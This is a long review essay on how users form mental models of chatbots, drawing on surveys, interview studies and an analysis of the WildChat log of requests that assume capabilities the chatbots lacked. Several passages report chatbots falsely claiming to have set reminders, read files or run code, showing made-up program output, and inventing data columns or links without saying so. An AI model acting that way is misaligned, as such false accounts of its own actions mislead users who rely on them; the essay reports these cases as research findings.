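# Users' mental models of chatbots: knowing what a system can do, predicting its behaviour, and relying on it

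## Mental models, scope and the claim to be tested

People who use a chatbot have some idea of what it can do and how it works, which researchers in human-computer interaction call a mental model. People use this model to explain what a system has done and to predict what it will do next. For example, a customer might open the chat window in a bank's app, see that a card bill is due, and type "remind me to pay tomorrow". The window looks the same whether or not the chatbot can send reminders, so the customer has to guess whether the request will work.

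A wrong guess about what the chatbot can do can cost the customer money. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same request, a reminder to pay the rent, and points out that a chatbot without a scheduler does not run again until the user writes. If it replies "I'll remind you", no reminder will come, and a customer who believed the reply may miss the payment. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. The bank may have installed a scheduler, but a customer who assumes it hasn't will never ask for a reminder. *Transparent Conversational Agents* (Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two mismatches: expecting a capability that is absent tends to end in a misunderstanding or a breakdown, while not knowing about one that exists makes the conversation less useful than it could have been.

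A customer with a more accurate idea of the chatbot may fare better, but that conclusion rests on several claims that could each be false.

### What a mental model is

*Some Observations on Mental Models*, by the psychologist Donald Norman (1983), gives the standard description, based on watching people use calculators, text editors, cameras and other devices. Their models were incomplete, and people had little ability to "run" them in their heads to work out what a device would do. The models were also unstable, because people forget the details of a system they have not used for a while, and people mixed up the features of similar devices. The models were simple too, because people would rather press extra buttons than think harder. Calculator users pressed the clear button several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. Norman thought this fairly sensible,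 since one rule then worked on every calculator. A customer who expects the bank's chatbot to set reminders because their phone does is probably saving mental effort in a similar way.

Norman also distinguished a user's mental model from a researcher's description of it. Researchers cannot inspect a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people type, predict or report. They can infer it wrongly even when the user's own idea is clear.

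In research on AI the term has since narrowed. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, define a user's mental model as an understanding of the system's strengths, its weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors. The last part comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, who give it a formal definition. Let *h* be a system that takes an input *x* and recommends an action *h(x)*. The error boundary is a function *f* that is true for every input on which the recommendation is correct and false for the rest:

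*f* : (*x*, *h(x)*) → {true, false}

The user's mental model, in its simplest form, is another function, *m* : *x′* → {true, false}, which is true where the user trusts the system to be right. Here *x′* is the features of the input that the user can see, which may differ from the features the system processes. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips medication even though the electronic record does not show it. The user follows bad advice where *m* is true and *f* is false, which is called over-reliance, and rejects good advice where *m* is false and *f* is true, which is called under-reliance.

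This definition suits a classifier that advises a doctor, because such a system always produces a recommendation and the doctor only has to judge whether it is correct. It fits the bank's chatbot less well, because the customer needs to know whether the chatbot handles reminders at all before asking whether it will handle this one correctly.

### Four layers of scope

A chatbot's scope is the set of things it can do, does well enough to be useful, and is allowed to do, in the form in which people use it. It helps to divide scope into four layers.

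Capabilities are what the product is equipped to do, such as open a web page or run code. Tang and colleagues' inventory covers the chatbot's tools and whether it can act after its turn ends, schedule future actions, keep a memory across sessions, and create obligations for other people (for example, by opening a ticket for the bank's staff). The customer's reminder depends on the ability to schedule. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) adds questions that users of more autonomous systems need to answer, such as whether the system can make permanent changes and whether a user can interrupt it without side effects.

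A chatbot's subject area is the range of topics it covers. Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction*, worked with chatbots that covered only the reimbursement of business travel. A bank's chatbot might cover the bank's own cards and loans but not a customer's tax return.

Competence is how well the product performs within that area. The bank's chatbot might explain an annual fee correctly but get the interest on a partly repaid balance wrong. Both questions are on topic and neither needs a special tool, so a user who knew only the other layers would have no reason to trust one answer more than the other.

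Permission covers which requests the product will refuse even though it could fulfil them. The bank may forbid its chatbot to recommend shares, although the underlying technology could write a fluent recommendation. Users can misjudge these limits too. One participant in the workshops behind *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) assumed that a chatbot would push back only on requests for something illegal. An operator's rules can be much stricter than the law, so a bank customer with the same assumption would not expect the refusal.

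The reminder could fail at any of these layers. There may be no scheduler, or the bank may have set up the chatbot only for mortgage questions. The chatbot may put the reminder on the wrong day, or the bank may not allow it to send messages outside the app. In every case the customer sees much the same thing, a reminder that does not arrive, and learns little about which layer failed.

### The language model and the product around it

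Current chatbots contain a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. This use of "model" is unrelated to "mental model". Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, define an AI model as trained parameters plus an architecture, and an AI system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The European Commission also counts an interface as a component of the system under the EU's AI Act. "Deployment" here means the whole product a user meets, made up of the language model and its tools, memory, instructions and interface.

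A chatbot's scope depends on how it is deployed. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* that a small number of models sit behind a very large number of apps, and users often cannot tell which model or version they are using. Two banks could license the same model, but only one might connect it to a scheduler. "Remind me to pay tomorrow" would then be a reasonable request only at that bank.

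Scope can differ even within one product. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running Python code that OpenAI released for GPT-4 in 2023. Paying subscribers at first had to switch it on, and later it became a default feature. Whether the belief "it can run my code" was true therefore depended on the date, the subscription and the settings. Calling a user's belief a misconception requires knowing how the product was set up at the time.

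A stronger model will usually raise competence in every product that contains it. But a headline about what a model can do is weak evidence about a particular product's tools, and even weaker evidence about its operator's rules. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, suspect that the blurred line between the original model, its adapted versions and the finished application confuses people's mental models, much as Norman's calculator users confused one machine with another.

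### Knowing what it does and knowing how it works

Liao and Vaughan also take up an older distinction between two kinds of mental model. A functional model is knowledge of what a system can do and how to use it, while a structural model is knowledge of how and why it works. The customer who knows that the bank's chatbot sets payment reminders has functional knowledge. With structural knowledge, the customer would also know that the language model produces an instruction for a separate scheduling program, which stores the date and sends the message.

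A 1987 report for the US National Research Council, *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, reserved the term "mental model" for knowledge of how a system works. Many computer users of the time printed a file by typing a nearly meaningless string of commands that they had memorised, and by the report's definition they had no mental model of the printing system. The definition was this strict because only an understanding of the mechanism lets a person work out actions for new tasks and explain the results of their actions. People who write about AI now use the term in almost the opposite way, since they credit a person who can tell where a system errs with a good mental model even if that person has no idea why it errs.

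Knowing a chatbot's scope is functional knowledge, so the 1987 argument gives reason to doubt that it will help users predict the chatbot's behaviour. A list of things a chatbot can do gives no direct guidance on a request missing from the list. But full structural knowledge is not available either. When Liao and Vaughan wrote, even experts could not fully explain why language models succeed at some tasks and fail at others.

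A middle way is to learn a little about how the deployment works without learning how the language model works. A user who knows that the chatbot runs only when they write to it can infer that it can't send reminders, monitor anything or get back to them later, without needing a list of its limits.

### Three things a user might predict

"Predicting the chatbot's behaviour" can mean predicting whether it will attempt a request, whether it will succeed, or what its reply will contain. Studies differ in which of these they measure, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

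A customer who asks a chatbot to set a reminder may correctly predict that it will attempt the task, and still be wrong about whether it will succeed. The chatbot may decline a request it cannot serve, make the necessary call to its scheduler, or reply "Reminder set" without making the call. Tang and colleagues keep these outcomes separate when they label replies. To the customer, a false confirmation can look identical to a real one until the next day. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues describe a similar case from 2024, in which ChatGPT was able to run code and plotted a chart of a public dataset about leaves, but used simulated data. Someone who predicted "it will make me a chart" was right about the attempt but wrong if they assumed the chart would show the real data.

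Predicting the content of a reply is different from predicting whether the reply will be right. Researchers use the word simulatability for how well a person can predict a system's output on an input not yet tried. In the terms of *Beyond Accuracy*, this concerns the decision boundary (which output the system gives for which input), whereas predicting success concerns the error boundary. In a task with two possible answers, a person who knows the right answer and whether the system will get it right can deduce the output. In open conversation, a chatbot could explain a card fee well in many ways, so a customer may be sure that the explanation will be good without being able to guess any of its sentences.

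The layers of scope differ in how much they help with these predictions. Knowing the chatbot's permissions and subject area mostly helps users predict what it will attempt. Its capabilities limit what it can do successfully, though it may attempt things it lacks the tools for. Competence is so directly tied to success that the claim risks being circular. If "knowing the scope" includes knowing exactly which questions the chatbot gets right, people who know the scope can predict success by definition, and there is nothing left to test. The claim is testable only when the knowledge is less specific than the prediction, for instance when a user learns that the chatbot is "good with fees, weak on interest" and must then judge whether it will answer a particular question about interest correctly.

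### The argument in four premises

The case for teaching people what a chatbot can do now looks like this:

1. Users can learn the chatbot's scope.
2. The chatbot keeps to that scope.
3. Knowing the scope improves users' predictions of its behaviour.
4. Better predictions improve their reliance on it.

If all four hold in the same situations, users who learn the system's scope will tend towards calibrated reliance, which means following the system when doing so gives the better decision and not otherwise.

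The claim that users can learn a chatbot's scope would be false if their beliefs about it were no more accurate after ample use, or after a clear explanation, than before. This is a serious possibility. Liao and Vaughan note that an established mental model is hard to change even when people know of evidence against it. The scope also changes when companies update their products, and Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues conclude that telling users once what a system can do is not enough.

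The premise that the chatbot keeps to its scope concerns the product, not its users. It fails if the same deployment sets a reminder on Monday and refuses an equivalent one on Tuesday, or if the chatbot regularly accepts requests it has no means to carry out. Some variation is expected, since a language model can give different outputs to the same input. Variation undermines the premise only when it is so large that no description of the scope stays true for long.

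The claim about prediction is false if people who know a chatbot's scope predict its behaviour on new requests no better than people who do not. Suppose a chatbot succeeds on 90 of every 100 requests. Someone who knows nothing about it and always predicts success will be right 90% of the time, so a high score alone does not show that a user has a good mental model. To beat that score, an informed user must correctly predict some of the ten failures and wrongly predict failure on fewer of the successes.

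Finally, better prediction would fail to improve reliance if people who could tell when a chatbot was likely to be wrong still followed it in the same cases as everyone else. They might be in a hurry, find checking too much trouble, or have no better source. The argument could also fail if each premise were true, but of different requests. Knowing the bank's rules might make a customer very good at predicting refusals. But a refusal contains no advice to follow or reject, so that skill would not help a customer who receives a confident but mistaken figure for the interest on the card.

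## Where users' mental models come from

A bank customer who opens the chat window for the first time already has some idea of what a chatbot is. That idea may come from comparing it with a bank clerk or a search engine, from an advert, or from something a friend said. The look of the window and the first few replies then add to it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses the term "folk theory" for an informal, often unspoken explanation that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to act towards it. Experts have folk theories too, and can hold one alongside the technical account.

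In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) collected folk theories of chatbots from focus groups of laypeople. Participants had formed these theories by interpreting terms like "machine learning", working backwards from their own conversations with chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what the chatbot is like and what to expect of it, and they shaped how people used it. Focus groups are good for finding out which ideas people hold, but they can't show how common each idea is.

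### Comparing a chatbot with a person

Researchers asked 16 people to use two customer-service chatbots, recorded their screens and interviewed them. The participants used both human-oriented and technology-oriented models to understand the chatbots and predict their behaviour. Customers with a human-oriented model expect a chatbot to offer what a member of staff would, and the researchers worried that the software could not handle a conversation at that level. This is less of a problem with current language models, so the expectation now tends to fail later, for example when a chatbot agrees to send a reminder but has no scheduler to send it.

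People also interpret a chatbot's expressions of certainty as they would a person's. Someone who claims to be 99% sure has usually weighed some evidence. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts methods for studying the insides of language models to suit non-experts, includes a quiz item in which a model writes that it is 99% sure the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. The correct answer is that the model generated the "99%" by predicting text, as it did the rest of the sentence. A user who treats the figure as a colleague's honest estimate will trust the claim too much.

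Whether users who compare a chatbot to a person trust it too much depends on the kind of person they have in mind. Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, interviewed 16 people who regularly used chatbots to look for information. Six of them compared the chatbots to people, including entry-level assistants, coworkers, domain experts and salesmen. One participant who thought of an entry-level assistant concluded that everything needed double-checking. Others thought the chatbots wanted to please and so oversold their abilities. This may be wrong as a description of software, but it is a useful warning, whereas someone who pictures a domain expert has less reason to check the answers.

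### Comparing it with a search engine or a database

More of Degachi and colleagues' participants compared chatbots to other technology, such as digital assistants, older rule-based chatbots, and phone text prediction. Some saw chatbots as more powerful search engines, while others thought the two could not be compared.

The search comparison was more common in a study by Brachman, Kunde and colleagues (2025), *Building Appropriate Mental Models*. In the study, 24 people from a large technology company looked for information with an agentic chatbot, one that can take steps on the user's behalf. According to *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), a summary of the study, 17 of the 24 talked about search when they described the chatbot, and only nine mentioned ideas like large language models. The comparison made sense, since they had just used the chatbot to search. But many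 judged the results by simple signs such as the length of a response instead of the credibility of its sources, and they were highly confident in wrong responses.

A search engine returns a list of pages, so the user can compare them and see who published each one. A chatbot usually writes a single answer, which may combine several sources or use none. A user who expects it to work like a search engine may therefore assume that every sentence comes from an existing page.

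Comparing a chatbot to familiar tools can also make people ask for too little. Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025) call this functional fixedness, a bias that keeps people using a new tool in familiar ways. They argue that it limits chat-based search most in complex and exploratory tasks. For example, a bank customer who types "card fee" gets the fee, but may never think to ask which card would cost least given how they spend.

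A stronger version of the same idea is that the chatbot fetches stored answers. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a separate analysis of the full dataset, gives the answers to a question about what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
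|--|--|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, based on learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A human in the background writes each answer | 6% |

The survey is large and weighted to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, so the database idea is clearly widespread. But respondents had to choose one of four answers, and none described a chatbot that searches the web and then writes a reply from what it finds, as many could by August 2025. Some of the 45% may have had such a chatbot in mind, although it doesn't look up "the exact answer" in a database.

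Asking people to choose between these answers also makes their ideas look more consistent than they are. Degachi and colleagues found that people could hold the database idea and the statistical one at the same time. One participant had heard that a chatbot calculates which word is likely to come next, but then described it as a system that "finds some corresponding resources in this database". Participants were especially likely to talk about a database when explaining a particular search. Eleven of the 16 were unclear about how the training data, the language model and their own question combined to produce a reply, and most had mental models too abstract to explain individual results.

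Of the 14 participants who gave their details, 13 had a master's degree and one had a doctorate, and the group's average self-reported technical knowledge was about 8 out of 10. So a respondent who picks "guessing which words should come next" in a survey may still reason about a database when they see an actual answer.

### Advertising, news and short lessons

People hear about AI products before they use them. Google's *Mental Models*, a guide for product designers, advises teams to consider how marketing, ads and manuals have already shaped a new user's expectations. These sources tend to make people expect what the best products can do, or what companies hope their products will do. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) notes that thousands of companies advertised AI agents that year, and cites Clippy, Microsoft's Office assistant, as an earlier case of an interface that promised more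 than the software could do.

The news adds the expectation that the system has a mind. *Six misconceptions about large language models* cites evidence that computer scientists increasingly describe their systems in human terms, and that news coverage amplifies this language. This evidence cannot show whether the language changes what readers believe, because people who already think of AI as human-like may write and read more of it.

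In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how language models learn from data. In the remaining part, the "machine" video explained how language models generate text, the "tool" video covered the tasks they suit, and the "companion" video presented them as possible social partners with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

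The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The increase came from cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), while ratings of physiological capacities stayed close to 1 in every group. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers had inferred others from the general picture it gave.

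The machine and tool videos did not change beliefs about mental capacities, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to correct human-like models with a short explanation. However, people who watched the tool video trusted the output of language models more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31), and both the machine and tool groups felt more confident than the no-video group about getting a language model to do what they wanted. Watching any video also made people surer of their ratings of mental capacities, although the average rating across the three video groups was no different from that of the no-video group.

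Nine months later, in August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question came with a response from a fictitious language model named Theta. Half of Theta's responses gave the right answer. Separately, half contradicted themselves, for instance by answering that diving is possible and then explaining that the area is off limits to divers. The researchers measured reliance as how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

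The companion video again led people to attribute greater mental capacities to language models, but it had no clear effect on reliance. Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time overall, and the averages for the four groups were all between 74% and 77%. Contradictions had a much larger effect, since people agreed with 85% of consistent responses and 62% of inconsistent ones. The machine video widened this gap, and people who watched it agreed with 87% of consistent responses and 57% of inconsistent ones.

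Chen and colleagues reasonably suggest that the machine message may help people stay vigilant, but extra vigilance did not mean better judgement in this task. Theta was right in half of its inconsistent responses and half of its consistent ones, so a contradiction gave no clue to the correct answer. Rejecting more of the inconsistent responses would have meant rejecting right answers along with wrong ones. Outside the experiment, a response that contradicts itself is probably wrong more often than one that doesn't, so being more willing to reject it could help.

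Participants were not good at spotting Theta's errors. They agreed with it in 71% of cases when it was right and 80% when it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer from memory. The experiment also measured only the immediate effect of one video, whereas people outside the laboratory hear many conflicting messages over months.

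### The interface

The evidence is mixed on whether a product's design influences what people think it can do. One would expect it to, because a chat window suggests a conversation and a search bar suggests a lookup. In 2024 researchers showed 45 people screenshots of a chatbot with 26 requests typed into it, and asked how likely it was to handle each one. The requests covered 11 capabilities, including mathematical reasoning, web access, access to local files, and memory. Some participants saw a plain design, others a black screen like a programmer's terminal, and others a design with lined paper, sticky notes and a handwriting font.

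The designs made no significant difference to expectations of any general skill or to most of the individual requests. With so many comparisons, the few differences that appeared could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that design doesn't matter, because each group had only 14 to 16 people. The designs may also have failed to suggest what the researchers intended, since participants did not see the handwritten design as more human-like than the terminal.

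The survey is more useful for showing what all three groups expected. People were most confident that the chatbot could answer factual questions, such as the capital of Portugal or the current US president, and least confident that it could open files on their computer or remember things from one conversation to the next. A chatbot needs recent information, or a way to look it up, to answer the question about the president. The doubts about files and memory were correct for many products in 2024, but a person who still has them today may never use these features in a chatbot that offers both.

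Adding information to the interface does not guarantee that users will interpret it as intended. Degachi and colleagues built four versions of a search chatbot, all of which searched the web before answering. The first showed only the reply, the second added links to sources, the third also showed the rewritten search query, and the fourth also showed a yes-or-no label for whether the response was in the source documents. Participants liked the links and often clicked on them, but most did not realise from them that the chatbot had searched online. Some had seen chatbots produce fake links, or add real ones after writing the answer, so they did not take a link under a reply as proof that the reply came from that page. The three people who did realise the chatbot had searched online already had more complete mental models.

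Average satisfaction fell from 5.0 out of 7 with the plainest version to 3.4 when links and queries appeared, then rose to 4.3 with the final version. But everyone used the versions in the same order, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the design and how much from participants growing tired or more critical.

The company name on a chatbot also shapes people's ideas of how it works. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people to walk through booking a hotel with Google's Gemini and with ChatGPT, and to draw where their data went. For Gemini, nine participants drew an agent that passes their request directly to a booking service. The other 12 included Google: four saw Gemini as an active assistant that works with Google, four as a window through which they reach Google, and four as Google itself. Those who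 saw Gemini as Google itself transferred their trust or distrust of Google to the chatbot. For ChatGPT, all 21 drew the agent and left out its maker, OpenAI.

The agent model was wrong about ChatGPT in an important way, because at the time ChatGPT could not book a hotel from its own interface, even with a plugin from the travel company Expedia. But it did ask for names and credit card details when users tried to book, much as a real booking agent would, and this probably encouraged the mistake. The study may have encouraged it too, because the researchers stopped participants before the last step and showed them a screenshot of a successful confirmation as the outcome. The screenshot came from Gemini, and that confirmation had not triggered a real booking either.

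A chatbot's replies are also part of its interface, and they can give a user who takes them at face value a false idea of the product. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a conversation in which a writer, Guinzburg, wanted ChatGPT's help with her texts. ChatGPT confidently said it had read them, but over the conversation it became clear that it was not retrieving them at all.

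### Other users

Interviews provide mostly incidental evidence that people learn about chatbots from each other. The participant whose explanation combined next-word prediction with a database introduced the prediction part with "I've heard that". Another, interviewed by Degachi and colleagues, explains chatbots to others by comparing them to an extreme version of the suggestions that appear when typing a message. A listener will learn from this comparison that a chatbot generates text rather than retrieving it, but may also underestimate the chatbot by concluding that it can do little more than finish sentences.

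A friend's accurate report about a chatbot can still mislead, because the friend's product or settings may differ. Someone who hears "It remembered what I told it last week" is likely to take this as a fact about chatbots in general, not just the friend's. People also pass on attitudes. Researchers who studied online communities found users presenting the chatbot as a "creative partner" and also as a "technology of power", but a newcomer can't learn from either description what it can do.

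### First experiences

Using a chatbot corrects these borrowed ideas to some extent. In Chen and colleagues' follow-up, people who had seen the companion video and then answered questions with Theta's help rated the cognitive capacities of language models lower than people who had only seen the video (5.41 against 5.83). The tool group showed a similar drop. Half of Theta's responses contradicted themselves, so its limitations were unusually obvious.

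People learn less about the mechanism from ordinary use. Among regular AI users in the Searchlight survey, 44% said that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database and 27% chose the correct answer, almost the same as in the whole sample. Frequent users did better on a different question, about how AI learns to write. A survey taken at one time can't show how anyone's ideas changed, but it is easy to see why use would not correct the database idea. When a chatbot correctly names the capital of Portugal, the reply looks the same whether the system looked it up or generated it.

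When something goes wrong, people interpret it using the ideas they already have. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people react to nonsensical replies. Those with a background in computer science or a lot of experience with language models treated a strange reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it on its own, and found it uncanny and frightening. One user might therefore learn to try again after a strange reply, while another might come to expect the system to act on its own.

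People also invent causes for variation they can't otherwise explain. A participant in Degachi and colleagues' study noticed large differences in the quality of replies at night and wondered whether website traffic was the cause. Users can't easily test a theory like this, because replies vary anyway and a good one at a quiet hour will seem to confirm it. Generalising from a few successes and failures also causes problems when users try to predict what a chatbot will get right.

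### When a wrong account predicts well

People can be wrong about how a chatbot works and still predict its behaviour correctly, so the 45% figure is not necessarily the share of people who will misjudge what a chatbot does.

Suppose the bank's chatbot searches the bank's help pages before it replies, and a customer believes that it looks up exact answers in a database. If the customer asks for a card's annual fee, they expect the chatbot to give the published figure. They also expect it to do worse on questions the bank has never written about, and to be out of date if the pages are. These predictions are sensible, even though a language model writes the reply and could still get the figure wrong. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that participants often assumed chatbots searched databases or rephrased online sources. The paper describes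 this as a misunderstanding of how a language model generates text, but notes that retrieval does happen when the product includes a search tool.

Thinking of a chatbot as a database can help users predict when it will answer correctly, even without a search tool, if they ask common questions. Language models learn from text in which well-known facts appear many times, so a user who expects one to name the capital of Portugal correctly will be right. One of Degachi and colleagues' participants reasoned similarly that a chatbot performs better on tasks people have often done before because those tasks appear a lot in its data. This rule would work equally well for someone who pictured the data as a set of files.

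The database model fails when there is no answer to retrieve. Another question in the *PatchLens* quiz concerns a chatbot with no search or lookup tools that confidently cites a court case that does not exist. A person who thinks of the chatbot as a database expects either a real case or a message that there isn't one, not a detailed citation of an invented case. They also have no reason to check the citation, because a database would return only cases it had on file.

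Whether a user's idea of a chatbot helps therefore depends on the product and the request. Vanderlyn and colleagues found that users had conflicting models of their travel-reimbursement chatbots, and that the accuracy of these models affected how well the conversations went. An earlier version of the study, *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024), compared several chatbots and found the largest effects where an expectation clashed with how the chatbot behaved. For example, people who expected a conversation over several turns found a simple question-and-answer system less usable, though the same expectation would have suited a chatbot that asks follow-up questions. This result makes sense, but the study made many comparisons, so some of its individual results may be due to chance.

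Users who understand how a chatbot works may still predict its behaviour poorly. A customer who knows that a language model predicts likely words can infer that it might invent a court case, but not whether its answer about a card fee is wrong. Several participants in Degachi and colleagues' study knew that chatbots generate text statistically but could not use this knowledge to explain a particular reply.

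In the Searchlight data, 51% of respondents knew that AI systems can make things up, but only 28% chose the correct explanation of how the systems produce their answers. At least 23% therefore knew about invented answers without choosing the correct explanation. For a customer deciding whether to check a reply, knowing that chatbots can invent answers is more useful than knowing how they produce them. The 51% may be an undercount, because the question asked about the term "hallucination", and a person can learn that chatbots invent things without hearing that word.

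## What a single request reveals about the user's assumptions

Users' requests show what they expect of a chatbot more directly than their descriptions of it in interviews, which they may not act on. If a user pastes a link and writes "look at this website", the request makes sense only if the chatbot can open web pages. If it can't, the request is evidence that the user is mistaken about what it can do.

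To judge a user's assumptions from a single request, a researcher has to work out which capability the request takes for granted and then find out whether the chatbot had it at the time. That capability may differ from what the user asks for. For example, someone may ask for a program that copies a table from a particular web page. A language model can write code, but this code has to refer to labels hidden in the page, so the request assumes that the chatbot can see the page.

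### Out-of-scope requests in older chatbots

Designers faced a simpler version of this problem before large language models. Task-oriented systems matched each message to one of a fixed list of intents, such as checking a balance or transferring money. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) call a request out-of-scope if users might reasonably make it but the system supports no matching intent. They consider such requests inevitable because most users don't fully know what a system can do.

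Their example is a personal finance chatbot that correctly answers a question about the user's balance. It then misclassifies an out-of-scope request as one it supports and gives an unrelated answer. It correctly classifies a third request as out of scope and gives a standard fallback reply. The unrelated answer is the more serious error, since a fallback reply at least prompts the user to try again or describes what the system covers.

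To measure how often systems make this error, Larson and colleagues paid online workers to write requests, and collected 22,500 that matched one of 150 supported intents and 1,200 that matched none. The most accurate system chose the right intent for about 96% of the supported requests, but no system caught more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones. The out-of-scope requests were also hard to produce. Even when the researchers designed prompts to elicit them, only about 69% of the results were out of scope, and sorting them took expert knowledge of the list of intents.

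If a chatbot has a fixed list of supported requests, a researcher can use it to tell which requests are out of scope. A chatbot built on a language model has no such list and can write a fluent reply to almost any request. To decide whether a request is out of scope, the researcher has to work out what fulfilling it would require and whether the deployment provides it.

### A log from a chatbot without tools

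Researchers can infer a user's assumptions from a single request only if they know how the chatbot was set up. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations from two chatbots that the researchers ran themselves on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and apps. Anyone could use the chatbots for free, without an account, if they agreed to the release of their conversations. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and about 76% used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 while the rest used GPT-4. The dataset includes a scrambled version of each user's IP address, so other researchers can link conversations that came from the same internet connection.

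Neither chatbot had any tools, so neither could open links, run code, produce images or recall earlier conversations. OpenAI was adding some of these features to its own ChatGPT product during the same period, so a user who knew ChatGPT had a feature could have wrongly expected it from a free copy elsewhere.

In a study released in 2025 and revised in 2026, O'Brien and colleagues searched this log for requests that assumed the chatbots had capabilities they lacked. They started with the 11,429 English conversations that contained a block of Python code. An inexpensive language model flagged every conversation that might assume one of eight capabilities, including doubtful cases, and a stronger model rechecked those and kept 957. A third model then suggested labels, and at least one researcher checked them against the conversation. After the team removed duplicates and conversations that were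 partly in other languages, 754 remained, and 450 of those contained at least one request that assumed a missing capability.

That is about 4% of the conversations they screened, but the true share could well be higher. Nobody read the conversations that the first model passed over, and the second model discarded about half of the candidate labels without a human check. The first model found all 12 of the researchers' test examples in each of ten runs, but the researchers had used the same 12 to write its instructions, so this doesn't show how well it would find unfamiliar cases.

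### What users took for granted

Four of the eight capabilities account for most of the 450 conversations:

| Presupposed capability | Example from the log | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal | Share of addresses that repeated it |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Web access | "look at this website, it shows how to create lag in mlforecast" | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Algebra | "compute the integral of x^(-1/3) from 0 to 27" | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
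| Code execution | "can you run the above code and test if it works" | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| Non-text output | "draw a picture for function gauss(0,1)" | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

The other four were rare. In eight conversations the user assumed that the model remembered an earlier session, and in seven that it had access to the user's own computer. In six, the user asked for code that worked with the latest version of some software, which might have been too new to appear in the model's training data. In five, the user tried to reset the chat with a command such as "clear". A few conversations fell under more than one heading.

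One of the seven requests that presupposed access to the user's computer was for a reminder to call someone in two days. O'Brien and colleagues took it to presuppose a calendar or reminder app on the user's device, but admit that this is unclear. The user might equally have expected the chatbot to send the reminder itself, like the bank customer who wants to pay a bill tomorrow. Either way, the user expected something the chatbot couldn't do, but the two expectations would come from different mental models.

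Users who assumed the chatbot had web access often gave it links to software documentation, or to a dataset they wanted a program to analyse. The chatbot had to guess what the links contained, and sometimes it guessed correctly. For the well-known Titanic passenger dataset, it used column names that worked, probably because the dataset appears often in its training data. For a less familiar weather dataset, it invented columns called Month, Day and Hour. When the program failed, it told the user to make sure these columns existed, without mentioning that it had made them up. A user who tried only the Titanic dataset would have had no reason to doubt that the chatbot could read the link.

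Of the categories of out-of-scope requests, algebra is the least convincing. O'Brien and colleagues counted a request if the user treated the chatbot as a calculator, whether or not the answer was correct, because a language model without tools doesn't calculate the way a calculator does. They even included "1+1", which the chatbot could answer, so the user's only mistake, if they made one, was about how it arrived at the answer. The difference was clearer with harder problems. When one user gave the chatbot eleven numbers and asked which of them add up to 389, it wrote a program, displayed "output" as if it had run the program, and offered two combinations that had the right total but included numbers that weren't on the list.

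The code execution category has the same weakness when the code is short. A language model can often predict what a beginner's exercise will print, so someone who asks for the output may be relying on that ability rather than assuming the chatbot runs programs.

### Refusals and repeated requests

A refusal is the clearest way for a chatbot to correct a user's assumption about what it can do. O'Brien and colleagues counted a refusal whenever the chatbot said something like "I cannot" or "I don't have access to" about itself, anywhere in the conversation. They found refusals in 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%). This is a lower bound, because the count leaves out hints such as a note that the code may need adapting to the page. In the other conversations the chatbot hedged, offered a program in place of the result, gave an answer without explaining where it came from, or claimed to have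 done something it could not do.

The chatbot refused requests for images and other non-text output most often, at 62.9%, compared with 25.3% for web access. The researchers suggest that this is because a chatbot limited to text can easily invent a summary of a web page but can't invent a picture. It did sometimes give links to images that did not exist.

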